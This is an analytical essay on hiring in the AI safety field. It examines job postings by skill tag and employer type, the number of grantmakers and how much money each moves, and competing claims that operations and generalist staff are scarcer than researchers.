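Zurek sorted some of the postings by type of employer. She used simple rules, such as whether the employer's name contained "university", after finding that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, often mistook private companies for NGOs. She also grouped leadership posts separately, and these can be at any type of employer. A dash in the table means she gave no figure.

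| Tag | AI companies (645 postings) | Public institutions (386) | NGOs (440) | Leadership posts (349) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 37.1% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 14% | 54.9% | 30% | 33.8% |
| Software engineering | 39.2% | 23.6% | – | 2.9% |
| Information security | 48.7% | – | – | 6% |
| Operations | 6.5% | – | – | 35.5% |
| Management | – | – | – | 52.4% |
| Outreach | – | – | 21% | – |

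At the AI companies, information security was the most common tag, ahead of software engineering and research. This partly reflects which jobs 80,000 Hours chooses to list. It labels its listings for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "AI safety, policy & security roles only", and in 2024 it narrowed its OpenAI listings further, to information security and direct safety work. A finance manager's job at one of these companies would rarely qualify, though the same job at a safety nonprofit might. The low figure for operations therefore doesn't show how many operations staff the companies hire. McAleese counts staff at companies and nonprofits differently in much the same way.

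The figures for public institutions depend heavily on AISI, which placed more than half of the postings. Without AISI, 171 postings remain, the policy share rises from 55% to 75%, research falls from 48% to 40%, and software engineering falls from 24% to 12%. The other public institutions mostly sought policy staff, while AISI also sought researchers and engineers.

NGOs placed 92 of the 253 outreach postings. Operations wasn't among their three most common tags, so it appeared on at most 92 of their postings (21%). It appeared on at least 30, which had both the operations and management tags. A more exact figure would be useful because the claim that the field lacks operations staff is largely about such organisations.

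Universities placed another 229 postings, 86% of which had the research tag. The four types of employer cover only 1,700 postings, so they leave out more than half of the data, including jobs at many small companies.

### Research skills in leadership posts

Only 8.6% of leadership posts, or about 30 of 349, had the research tag. Zurek had expected many more and concluded that turning researchers into leaders is "likely not the way to go". She also cautioned that the tags cover only the most important skills and that many leaders may still need technical knowledge.

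The result also depends on her definition of leadership, which covers job titles containing words such as "Chief", "Director", "Head" and "Founder". A research manager or technical team lead may have none of these words in their title. In the full dataset, 148 postings had both the research and management tags, but only about 30 leadership posts involved research, so at least 118 of the 148 must be outside the leadership group. The 8.6% therefore describes people who run organisations or departments better than it describes everyone who leads research.

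Advertisements also show which skills employers emphasise, which may differ from the backgrounds of the people they hire. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a later review of publications about hiring, Zurek guessed that a significant share of current NGO leaders are or used to be researchers. Many may have founded their organisation or moved up within it without anyone advertising the job.

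### How a new tag shrank operations

Until mid-2024, 80,000 Hours also used the operations tag for strategy jobs, which then got their own tag. The total of 702 operations postings therefore includes some strategy jobs. Claude used the ratio of strategy to operations postings after the change to estimate that about 554 of the 702 were for operations jobs. On that estimate, operations falls from 19.2% of all postings to about 15.2%, and from fourth place to fifth, behind information security.

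The change looks larger when postings are compared over time. Zurek's figures imply that about 1,210 postings appeared before June 2024 and 2,440 afterwards. If Claude split the older operations postings in the same ratio as the later ones, roughly 330 of the 702 date from before the change and 370 from after it. The operations tag would then have fallen from about 27% of postings to 15%. A plot of the tag would appear to show demand for operations staff nearly halving in mid-2024, even though the estimated share of operations jobs in the narrower sense was about 15% in both periods.

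Zurek called the correction unreliable because the ratio may have differed in earlier years. The correction probably also removes slightly too many postings, since some later jobs have both tags and would still count as operations. The leadership figures are similarly uncertain. Some of the 35.5% of postings with the operations tag were probably strategy jobs, but adding the two shares would count some postings twice.

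A study can reasonably count strategy as operations or leave it out, because some jobs, such as a chief of staff who plans an organisation's budget and priorities, involve both. But including strategy raises operations from about 15% of advertised jobs to as much as 27%, so a claim that demand for operations workers has risen or fallen needs to use the same definition throughout.

### Where the technical jobs are

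The tags don't separate technical jobs from non-technical ones, and the split is hard to infer because the research and policy tags overlap. Both tags appear on 414 postings, 47% of policy postings and 26% of research postings. One of these jobs might be for a lawyer studying who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and another for an engineer designing safety tests for a regulator. The first is governance research and the second is technical work, but both could have the same tags.

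Legal jobs show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Of the 44 postings tagged "legal", 25 were also tagged "research". Zurek later warned that "research" in articles about hiring usually means technical research but sometimes includes legal or policy research.

The table shows how many jobs would count as technical under several plausible rules.

| Rule for a technical job | Postings | Share |
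|---|---|---|
| Research tag | 1,571 | 43% |
| Research tag but no policy tag | 1,157 | 32% |
| Research or software engineering tag | 1,967 | 54% |
| The same, without the 414 research and policy jobs | 1,553 | 43% |
| Research, software engineering or information security tag | 2,227 to 2,419 | 61% to 66% |
| The same, without the 414 research and policy jobs | 1,813 to 2,005 | 50% to 55% |

The last two rows are ranges because Zurek published how often each pair of these tags occurred together, but not how often all three did. The technical share could be from a third to two thirds. Much of that range depends on whether to count information security staff, who protect AI models from theft and attack. Their work is technical, but whether it is technical safety research is debatable.

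Dividing the postings into research and non-research is simpler, because each one either has the research tag (1,571) or doesn't (2,083). The split is still approximate, since 80,000 Hours may leave the tag off a job that involves some research.

### Testing claims of shortage

The postings are good evidence that the field has more than a few openings for people who don't do research. Of the 3,654 postings, 2,083 (57%) had no research tag, and many of these listed skills in policy, security, operations or management. The postings don't show that people with these skills are hard to find.

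In *Utilising online job advertisements to identify labour market imbalances*, Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, treats a rise in advertisements as a possible sign of demand, and as a sign of shortage only in combination with other information. In a study of about 134 million advertisements, it also looked at how long each one stayed online and whether employers advertised in foreign languages, both of which can indicate difficulty in hiring. It still couldn't measure the supply of workers. Zurek published no figures on how long jobs stayed open, how many people applied or whether anyone was hired.

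British statistics show how much difference this information makes. IFF Research's *Employer Skills Survey 2024* (2025), carried out for the government, asked employers whether they had failed to fill a vacancy because applicants lacked the right skills, qualifications or experience. Only 27% of 938,800 vacancies were unfilled for that reason. Between 2022 and 2024, vacancies fell by 37%, while the number that employers couldn't fill for lack of skills fell by 53%.

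A type of job with fewer postings can therefore have more hard-to-fill vacancies. If employers struggled to fill 20% of the 1,571 postings with a research tag and 60% of the 702 with an operations tag, about 314 research and 421 operations vacancies would be hard to fill. With the percentages reversed, the numbers would be about 943 for research and 140 for operations. Zurek's data are compatible with either case.

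Outreach appeared on only 6.9% of postings, which is compatible with Green-Lowe's claim that the field has too few advocates. An organisation that can't raise money for a lobbyist won't advertise for one, however useful the lobbyist would be. 80,000 Hours might also tag a lobbying job as policy instead of outreach, so the postings can't supply an alternative to Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates.

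### Jobs that never reach the board

Zurek expected leadership and senior posts to be heavily underrepresented, because organisations often fill them without advertising publicly. 80,000 Hours describes the same problem in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). Its job board had relatively few senior jobs, although employers often told it that they wanted people with decades of experience. If employers fill their hardest-to-fill jobs mostly through personal contacts, the worst shortages could barely show up in the data.

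Staff at 80,000 Hours also choose what goes on the board. They check the vacancy pages of organisations they know, take suggestions, and usually spend less than a minute on each job at a familiar employer. 80,000 Hours says the board may miss good jobs at new organisations, at large employers with many vacancies, and outside the United States and Britain. Zurek's data is therefore unlikely to include research jobs at Chinese universities, for much the same reason that McAleese's headcount might miss researchers there.

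These choices also affect trends. The board's average number of AI-related postings rose from 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024, an increase of 67%, but 80,000 Hours said part of the trend might come from its getting better at adding jobs. Measured demand for policy skills also rose after mid-2023, around the time the organisation moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Employers probably wanted more policy staff and 80,000 Hours probably looked harder for policy jobs, but the published figures don't separate the two effects.

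The board's listing rules changed again after the period Zurek studied. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. This removes no AI postings, but it would raise AI's share of the board even if AI hiring did not grow. Zurek hopes to repeat her analysis after a year, and could avoid this problem by counting AI postings directly.

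Zurek didn't treat the postings as a measure of what employers lack. She counted 890 jobs with a policy tag, but wrote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that there was "close to zero information" publicly available about the hiring needs of policy and governance organisations. She also asked for a reliable 2026 estimate of how many people work full-time on AI safety, including advocates, field-builders and operations staff.

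## Grantmakers: whether 30 to 60 people are too few

Much of the money for the researchers, advocates and training programmes in these counts passes through a few dozen people. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. They directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected more than a billion in 2026. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years as a grantmaker, and he thought the field was missing good grants because nobody had time to assess them.

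Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, put the claim more strongly in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026, posted as lukeprog). He wrote that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

The $30 million figure isn't typical of the whole field. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the job advertisement for the same hiring round, puts the average at more than $10 million a year per grantmaker. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says a junior grantmaker at another funder probably won't move $30 million, but that the field still needs dozens more grantmakers. These sources all have an interest in the claim that more grantmakers are needed. Muehlhauser was recruiting, Hazell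 was about to join another funder (the Astralis Foundation), and Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

Hazell suggests comparing what a grantmaker could fund with what one researcher could produce. If a funded worker costs $250,000 a year, $30 million pays for 120 workers for a year. If other funders would have supported 90% of them anyway, the new grantmaker still adds 12 workers to the field, provided there are 12 more good people to fund. The cost and the percentage are invented, but the calculation shows why grantmakers find the argument persuasive.

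### Who counts as a grantmaker

Hazell called his figure of 30 to 60 FTEs a "20 minute low-confidence estimate". Adding programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. He guessed that he had spent a third of his own time on work other than grantmaking, such as hiring and writing strategy memos. If that is typical, counting only the time spent on grantmaking would reduce his figure to 20 to 40 FTEs.

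Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from an online funding platform, gives staff figures for 13 funders as of 1 November, which total 140 FTEs, including some support staff. Coefficient accounts for 75, but only 43 of its staff work on grants in AI-focused teams. If the other funders had the same proportion of grant staff, the 13 would have about 80 grantmakers. That is well above Hazell's main estimate but within his wider one, so how grantmakers are defined could alone explain the difference.

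Part-time grantmakers are even harder to count. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, used 12 part-time recommenders to choose $63 million of grants in its main 2026 round. Another 40 or so people can each approve smaller grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform, has 15 part-time evaluators. These roughly 67 people, or fewer if some hold two roles, might amount to only a few FTEs. Manifund's figure for SFF includes the 10 staff who run the process but not the people who choose the grants.

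Hilton's and McAleese's counts include hardly any grantmakers, and McAleese put Coefficient's staff under "research". Zurek's job postings have no grantmaking tag, so grantmaking vacancies are spread among policy, strategy and other categories. Some civil servants also make grants. AISI runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, but a count by employer would put the staff who manage it under government.

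### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch, who runs a small grant fund, challenged the claim in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. He extrapolated McAleese's counts to about 1,400 FTEs in 2026 and assumed there were 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has about 10 staff, that is roughly three grants per grantmaker, and he expected a typical grantmaker to handle many more. He also suspected that many grants were renewals, which need less review.

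The result depends on who is included. The first two rows of the table apply the proportions in McAleese's tables to Abramovitch's 1,400. The second row excludes staff at the largest AI companies and at government bodies, since their employers don't need grants to pay them. The last two rows use Kidd's range for the size of the field.

| Workers included | Number | Per grantmaker, if there are 30 | If there are 50 | If there are 60 |
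|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff only | 770 | 26 | 15 | 13 |
| Staff who may depend on grants | 1,100 | 37 | 22 | 18 |
| Abramovitch's total | 1,400 | 47 | 28 | 23 |
| Kidd's lower figure | 2,000 | 67 | 40 | 33 |
| Kidd's upper figure | 4,000 | 133 | 80 | 67 |

The ratio varies tenfold, from 13 to 133. The second row fits Abramovitch's question best, and it makes the workload look even lighter than he suggested. The 1,100 in that row is probably too high, because it includes some academics on university salaries and staff at smaller companies with investors or customers.

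A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as "cb", speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low because McAleese had missed academics and staff at AI companies. Many of these people already have salaries, so including them raises the number of workers per grantmaker but is weak evidence that grantmakers have more work.

cb's more important objection was that the ratio should use people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Coefficient spends a lot of time finding such people and helping them start organisations. Even a renewal can involve long discussions about strategy and important hires.

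Abramovitch accepted that bringing people into the field takes longer, but found the rest unconvincing. He argued that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do direct work instead, so the ratio of grantmakers to workers must matter. Almost anyone might count as a potential worker, so comparing grantmakers with potential workers would make grantmakers look scarce however many there were. He also thought that if funders had more money than projects to spend it on, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and start projects.

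A ratio of 28 to 1 isn't extreme enough to settle the matter, though Abramovitch is right that an extreme ratio would be informative. Manifund's two FTEs funded 144 projects in 2025, or 72 each, although outside volunteers and donors chose many of them. Coefficient listed 232 grants that year in its two main funds for this work. An *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* from July 2026 put Coefficient's AI safety grant staff at about 30, which suggests roughly eight grants each. Coefficient's average grant was about $1.8 million, compared with about $41,000 at Manifund, so the difference in grants per person doesn't show that either has too many or too few people.

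A better test would compare the work waiting for grantmakers with the time they have. There is a shortage if

projects worth considering × hours per project > grantmakers × hours each can spend on grants

Suppose 50 grantmakers each have 1,000 hours a year for grants, or 50,000 hours in total. Assessing 1,000 written proposals at 20 hours each would take 20,000 hours, leaving 30,000 to spare. But if 300 of the 1,000 were instead projects that grantmakers had to plan and find a founder for, at 150 hours each, the total would be 59,000 hours and the field would be short of grantmakers. This calculation doesn't use the number of people already working on AI safety.

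The number of worthwhile projects waiting per grantmaker could therefore show a shortage. Hazell says he regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay plausible proposals because it lacked staff, but neither he nor Muehlhauser says how many.

Counting projects that don't exist yet also requires some idea of how often grantmakers can create good ones. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought this was the main question because he believed the field had plenty of money but few strong applicants. He wanted much more evidence that grantmakers succeed at creating good projects, and pointed out that nearly everyone thinks they need more staff.

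The public evidence consists mostly of success stories. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel (2025) describes a researcher who asked Coefficient for $10,000 for computing. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger and gave him and a colleague $1 million, which led to Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. Hazell says many of the most impressive examples are too sensitive to publish. Without seeing the failures, outsiders can't tell how often this approach works.

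### Organisations that could spend more

The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that money had to sit unused. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF, where he has sometimes been a recommender, spends a month or two investigating and then gives millions to organisations like these. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same without more grantmakers, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

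Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations but gave four reasons why a good one might still lack money:

- It wants to rely less on Coefficient, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could do some good with the extra money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and Coefficient can't keep rechecking every grantee.
- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

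Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. The first is a shortage of other donors, and the second is a choice about which grants are worth making. Muehlhauser added that most of the new staff time on his team would probably go into strategy and starting projects, which take much longer than assessing applications. This explains why SFF can work quickly while people at Coefficient feel short of staff, but it also makes his case depend more on the answer to Scher's question.

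Later events partly support Alexander. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Both were already established and could evidently use much more money. Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August alone, compared with $351 million in all of 2025.

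Coefficient did this partly by making larger grants and changing how it approved them. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Because the amount each grantmaker moves can change quickly, it is harder to predict how many grantmakers the field needs. Doubling the money wouldn't necessarily require twice as many people. Coefficient still says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. It also expects to keep rejecting good proposals to concentrate on its priorities, which more staff wouldn't necessarily change.

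### A shortage of people or a high bar

In May, Muehlhauser extended the deadline for grantmaker and generalist jobs because too few people had applied. A rejected applicant later posted an email in which Coefficient said it had received more than 1,500 applications. The round included jobs in biosecurity, so not all of these people wanted to work on AI. Still, Coefficient clearly had plenty of people willing to do the work but too few that it wanted to hire.

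When a reader asked why Coefficient didn't offer unfilled jobs to the next-best candidates, Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes does, but that it doesn't hire anyone below a high bar, partly because managers have little time. Hazell thought experienced people who could manage others were much scarcer than bright young applicants. Part of the grantmaker shortage therefore seems to be a shortage of managers, and adding junior grantmakers could make the manager shortage worse.

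Another reason for caution, Hazell points out, is that a manager can check a researcher's paper before publication but may struggle to review a grantmaker's judgement quickly. Mendel feared that seriously lowering the hiring bar would do long-term harm, although he admitted that Coefficient might be making the wrong trade-off. Hazell thought Coefficient had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

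Pay is a rough test of how much the missing grantmakers are worth. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* offered grantmakers total compensation of $189,000 to $280,000. Even the top figure is less than 1% of $30 million. If every unfilled job left $30 million idle for a year, it would be worth paying much more, hiring extra managers or giving several borderline candidates a trial. Selective hiring still makes sense if a poor grantmaker could do serious damage. 80,000 Hours reports that some grantmakers regret past grants, including advocacy grants that caused a political backlash.

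Grantmakers can be hired without a long career in AI safety. Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired straight from university or during or after graduate school. A reader objected that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Abbey Chaver, who funds work on AI security, describes starting out as a product manager at technology companies. Trevor Levin, one of Muehlhauser's four, had worked in housing policy before beginning a law degree and running AI safety courses.

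Coefficient's staff profiles show a similar range of backgrounds among people who joined in 2026. Aidan Ewart had been an undergraduate at Bristol and a research fellow at Anthropic. Ed Williams came from the British civil service, and Samantha Wright had funded communications about climate change. Erin Robertson had run a field-building charity, and Ben Goldhaber had helped start new organisations. Hiring Robertson and Goldhaber added two grantmakers but took experienced field-builders from other organisations, so it would not increase a count that includes both roles.

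Some potential candidates don't want the job. Mendel says that his team looks for people who could succeed in research, and that most of them would rather stay in research. When he received his own offer, he was the only candidate left. Darius Meissner, a chief of staff at Coefficient, spoke to more than 30 people before accepting his job. He recalls in Coefficient Giving's *What Surprised Our Staff About Working at Coefficient Giving* (2026) that many of them thought he would do more good by working on the problems directly.

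### Growth in grantmaking teams

Grantmaking teams have grown more slowly than the money they handle. Hazell estimated from archived staff lists that Coefficient's programme staff for catastrophic risks, including biosecurity, grew to between 2 and 2.5 times its size from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, or about 26% to 36% a year. The annual commitments for technical safety, security and field-building more than doubled in 2025, from $168 million, and were on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Mendel's technical team tripled in about a year but still had only three grant investigators, who were handling more than $140 million.

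The two funder bulletins suggest that hiring continued in 2026. Between July and November, Coefficient's total staff rose from about 180 to 217, and its grant staff on AI rose from about 30 to 43. The second increase may be partly artificial, because the bulletin's figure for all grant staff rose from 70 to 119 in the same period. Including support staff, Coefficient's AI safety total rose only from 70 to 75. By the same measure, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, grew from 13 to 18, and Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, grew from 8 to 11.

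Some of the growth at individual funders comes from people moving between them. Hazell went from Coefficient to Astralis, and Michael Belinsky left Schmidt Sciences, where he led AI safety grantmaking, for the OpenAI Foundation. Training could add new grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a fellowship in which trainees help investigate grants and start projects.

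In September, Coefficient said it was "hiring aggressively", but by 15 October its careers page listed no open roles, according to Manifund. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis had none at the start of November, though all four funders accepted general expressions of interest. The OpenAI Foundation was recruiting for 15 jobs, two of them especially relevant to AI safety. The other funders may have been training recent hires or waiting until they had enough managers, but good candidates had few grantmaking jobs to apply for that month.

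## Generalists: the claim that non-research staff are the scarcest

In April 2026, Neav Topaz and colleagues at Kairos and Constellation published a list of scarce workers in AI safety that includes grantmakers, programme managers, field-builders, recruiters, chiefs of staff, founders, communications staff and senior operations people. They called many of these workers "generalists" and argued that the field lacked them more than it lacked researchers.

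They wrote that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers. They expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and other fellowships to train about 300. They were fairly confident because they had run training programmes for two years, hired staff themselves and spoken to about 30 senior people in the previous six months. They were also promoting their Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists announced in the same post. Later in the year, Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving, partly to expand this kind of work.

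Topaz and colleagues argued that generalists are harder to find than researchers, and that the field can't turn its money and ideas into projects without them. They didn't claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher.

### Why the headcounts disagree

An estimate of a few thousand researchers and a few hundred others gives a ratio of roughly ten to one, while McAleese's count splits almost evenly between technical and non-technical staff. Part of the difference is that McAleese classes policy researchers as non-technical, while the first estimate includes them among researchers. The totals differ too, since "a few thousand" researchers is more than everyone McAleese counted.

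Topaz and colleagues didn't publish a list of the people they had in mind. When McAleese's organisations were sorted earlier by whether they do research, between 159 and 382 FTEs were non-research, depending on whether governance counts as research. That is close to "a few hundred", so the two sources roughly agree on the number of non-research workers and mainly disagree on the number of researchers.

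One row of the table moves a fifth of the research side across, an invented share, to allow for support staff at research organisations.

| How the workers are divided | One side | Other side | Ratio | Who looks scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical or non-technical (McAleese) | 604 | 500 | 1.2 | Hardly anyone |
| Research or non-research, with "governance" as non-research | 722 | 382 | 1.9 | Non-research staff |
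| Research or non-research, with "governance" as research | 945 | 159 | 5.9 | Non-research staff |
| The same, after moving a fifth of the research side | 756 | 348 | 2.2 | Non-research staff |
| Topaz and colleagues | A few thousand | A few hundred | About 10 | Non-research staff |
| Direct or complementary (Hilton, 2022) | 400 | 800 | 0.5 | Direct workers |

Hilton's figures, uncertain as they are, point to the opposite shortage.

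The ten-to-one ratio may also be partly due to which workers a larger count adds. Kidd's total of 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs would leave 1,700 to 3,700 researchers if 300 people did other work, which fits what Topaz and colleagues wrote. But many of the researchers missing from McAleese's tables work at universities and AI companies, whose administrators, recruiters and lawyers nobody counts as AI safety workers. Adding the researchers without the people who support them makes generalists look scarcer than they are. A professor may need no generalists from the field, while a nonprofit that runs fellowships may need more generalists than researchers.

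### What the fellowships train people for

The 20 research fellowships listed include those at GovAI and IAPS, which train policy researchers. The seven non-research programmes cover journalism, communications, starting organisations (two programmes), jobs in American and European policy, and organising university groups. Someone who wants to work on AI policy could therefore be classed as research or non-research, depending on which fellowship they join.

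By these numbers, there are about seven or eight research fellows for each non-research fellow. The workforce that Topaz and colleagues describe is slightly more weighted toward research. If it has 3,000 researchers and 300 other workers, the fellowships train 0.7 to 0.8 people a year for each researcher and one for each other worker. Comparing fellowship places alone therefore doesn't show that the field trains too few generalists.

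A better argument is that few of the 300 are training for the jobs listed as scarce. None of the seven programmes mainly teaches people to manage a fellowship or be a chief of staff. The closest is Pathfinder, Kairos's programme for university organisers, but Topaz and colleagues say most of its fellows want to be researchers. They estimate that Pathfinder and a few places on Constellation's Astra Fellowship supply only 5 to 10 field-building generalists a year. Kairos grew from 3 to 12 staff during 2026 and planned to have 18 by the end of the year, so it could have hired all of them itself.

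The research figure is also uncertain. Topaz and colleagues took it from an analysis that extrapolated from data up to late 2024. The figure includes SPAR, a part-time research programme that Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round. Two rounds of 500 would make up 40% to 50% of all research fellows. Many SPAR participants are presumably students who won't look for a job for some time.

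### Clay's critique of research training

Chris Clay had made a similar argument in 2025. He had finished a selective fellowship for young people, then spent six months applying unsuccessfully for others. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and found only three for people who didn't want to do research. Uladzislau Linnik, an operations manager trying to enter the field, later found about six programmes for generalists. Linnik left out incubators for new organisations, while Topaz and colleagues included two in their seven, so the counts cover different things and don't show how quickly such programmes grew.

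Clay was mainly concerned about who ends up in non-research jobs. Fellowships select people for research ability, and employers then treat a fellowship as a sign of commitment even when hiring a manager or an advocate. Many people in those jobs are therefore using their second-best skill. Clay thought someone at the 94th percentile in research, who would not get a fellowship, might easily be at the 99th percentile in government work or advocacy.

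Clay illustrated this with two invented candidates for a senior management job. One had gone through MATS and become a research manager. The other had an MBA and had managed people at a technology company before discovering AI safety. He expected employers to prefer the MATS graduate because that person would look more committed.

A manager with long hiring experience replied that he would prefer the MATS graduate, but for a different reason. He had trained researchers to be adequate managers, but didn't think he could train the other candidate to understand the research well enough to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and described teaching maths to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out.

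These replies are convincing about jobs managing technical teams, but much less so about organising conferences, raising money or running a policy fellowship, which are most of the jobs at issue. The hiring manager also weakened his own case a little by saying that he had hired at least four people who looked less committed than either of Clay's candidates. He thought he might have missed two or three of them if whoever read their applications hadn't recognised what made them stand out.

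Clay also cited a survey in which 25 leaders of the effective altruism movement named the most valuable skills to recruit for. He described the top seven as management or communications skills. The same hiring manager objected that two of them, "leadership / strategy" and "government and policy expertise", were neither. He added that the field already put a lot of effort into policy training, and that nobody knew how to teach leadership. The survey was about the whole movement, so it is weak evidence on AI safety.

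Training might be scarce because beginners are riskier in these jobs. One reader suggested that a poor research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, while poor operations work can seriously harm an organisation. Clay had heard the same from employers. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* attributes unfilled field-building jobs partly to qualified candidates choosing direct work instead.

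### "Hard" and "soft" operations

Topaz and colleagues divide operations work into two kinds to explain why non-research jobs can be hard to fill even when hundreds of people apply. "Hard" operations, such as finance, legal work and human resources, require professional expertise, and an organisation can usually hire for them from outside the field. "Soft" operations, such as managing programmes or finding talent, require commitment to the mission and a good understanding of the field. For example, the director of a fellowship has to judge which applicants and projects are promising, which a capable events manager from another industry may be unable to do at first.

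An accountant at a safety nonprofit is part of the field's workforce, so a study of its size or cost should include them. A study of shortages should probably leave them out, because the nonprofit can hire from among all accountants, not just those who know about AI. The invented organisation of 20 described earlier has 12 researchers and 8 other staff, or 1.5 researchers per non-researcher. If three of its four operations staff do finance, payroll and legal work, only five of the eight need to know the field, and counting only those five raises the ratio to 2.4.

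Outsourcing also affects the number of people counted in hard operations. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, executives almost always leave payroll and taxes to other staff or outside consultants. An organisation that employs a bookkeeper has one more worker in a headcount than one that pays a firm for the same service.

The boundary is difficult to draw. Human resources is on the "hard" list, but recruiters are on the list of scarce generalists. 80,000 Hours similarly asks for less knowledge of AI safety from someone who builds HR systems than from someone who leads recruitment. Zurek adds that almost every operations job at a small organisation requires some familiarity with the field, while many at a larger one don't. The same job could therefore change from soft to hard as its employer grows.

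Employers also disagree about how long outsiders need to learn the field. In the interviews that Linnik and Enisa Ismaili published in 2026, several people said an experienced professional could learn enough in weeks. One organisation had hired someone with no AI safety background to build relationships with institutions, and reported excellent results. A forum reader who had led an AI safety organisation doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who thought so had low standards.

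Outsiders get some of these jobs. A panel announcement, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, describes a people and operations manager at Apollo Research who had worked for a consultancy, an online retailer and the government of Singapore. That job seems to combine hard and soft operations, so the example doesn't show how much an outsider needs to know.

### Hundreds of applicants, few judged qualified

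The most direct evidence of a shortage comes from hiring rounds. Topaz and colleagues report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom none to five are qualified. They say the figures come from their own experience and anecdotes from organisations they know, and they don't name the employers.

They counted applicants as qualified only if they were committed to the mission, knew the field well and were generally competent. They also mainly had in mind jobs that required more knowledge than a BlueDot course provides, so their evidence doesn't cover most hard operations. This evidence shows that employers struggle to fill jobs that need an unusual combination of qualities, which is a narrower finding than a shortage of non-research staff.

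The number of applicants judged qualified depends heavily on how many requirements they must meet at once. Suppose 500 people apply, and one in five meets each of the three requirements, independently of the others. Only 4 would meet all three. If the employer were willing to teach new staff about the field, 20 of the same applicants would qualify.

Other accounts suggest that the pool is better than "0 to 5" implies. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a follow-up to the study by Linnik and Ismaili, adds 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation had received 670 applications for one special-projects job, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who looked ready to advance. But another organisation found that applicants with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, and a recruiter met some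 applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs.

For the original interview study, Linnik and Ismaili approached about 20 organisations and drew on seven interviews and one written answer, mostly from field-building and governance organisations. One leader of a small, established research organisation said that operations hiring was not among its main problems, because it had filled its last difficult vacancy through a referral. Someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half of the jobs they fill each year are close to operations. Both accounts could be true, since an organisation with good contacts may never notice a shortage that others face.

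Zurek's May 2026 review of hiring publications is the widest survey of this evidence. She concluded that operations jobs were among the hardest to fill, but the newest good estimate of the whole workforce she found was Hilton's. Without a reliable count across all roles, nobody can say how large the shortage is relative to the number of generalists already employed. She also found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, who are on the list from Topaz and colleagues.

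Zurek's sources are less independent than they may appear. She warned that she relied heavily on a few people and organisations. She had been an Astra fellow, and Topaz, Kidd, Linnik and Ismaili all commented on her draft. Linnik and Ismaili provide some independent support, because they had almost finished their first article before they learned of the one by Topaz and colleagues. But they were generalists looking for a way into the field, and they acknowledged that this made them more likely to see a gap.

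### High standards, or unclear ones

Employers may be short of generalists partly because of how they hire them. One professional in the follow-up study went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team. Interviewees also described organisations that openly preferred an empty post to the risk of a bad hire. A reader who had worked in regulated finance said his industry usually treats the empty post as the bigger risk.

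Employers disagree about what standards to apply, which makes high standards harder to defend. In the original interviews, some looked first for commitment to the mission and expected to teach the rest, while others looked first for professional skill and assumed that anyone willing to accept the pay must be committed. The same applicant could be a strong candidate at one organisation and fail the first screening at another. One person who matches candidates with jobs had to screen for "taste" and "judgment" without an agreed definition of either.

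Employers also differ in how much knowledge of the field they require. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations described their hiring needs. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person enough background for most jobs outside technical research. But the hiring rounds that Topaz and colleagues describe required more than a BlueDot course, though the jobs may have been different.

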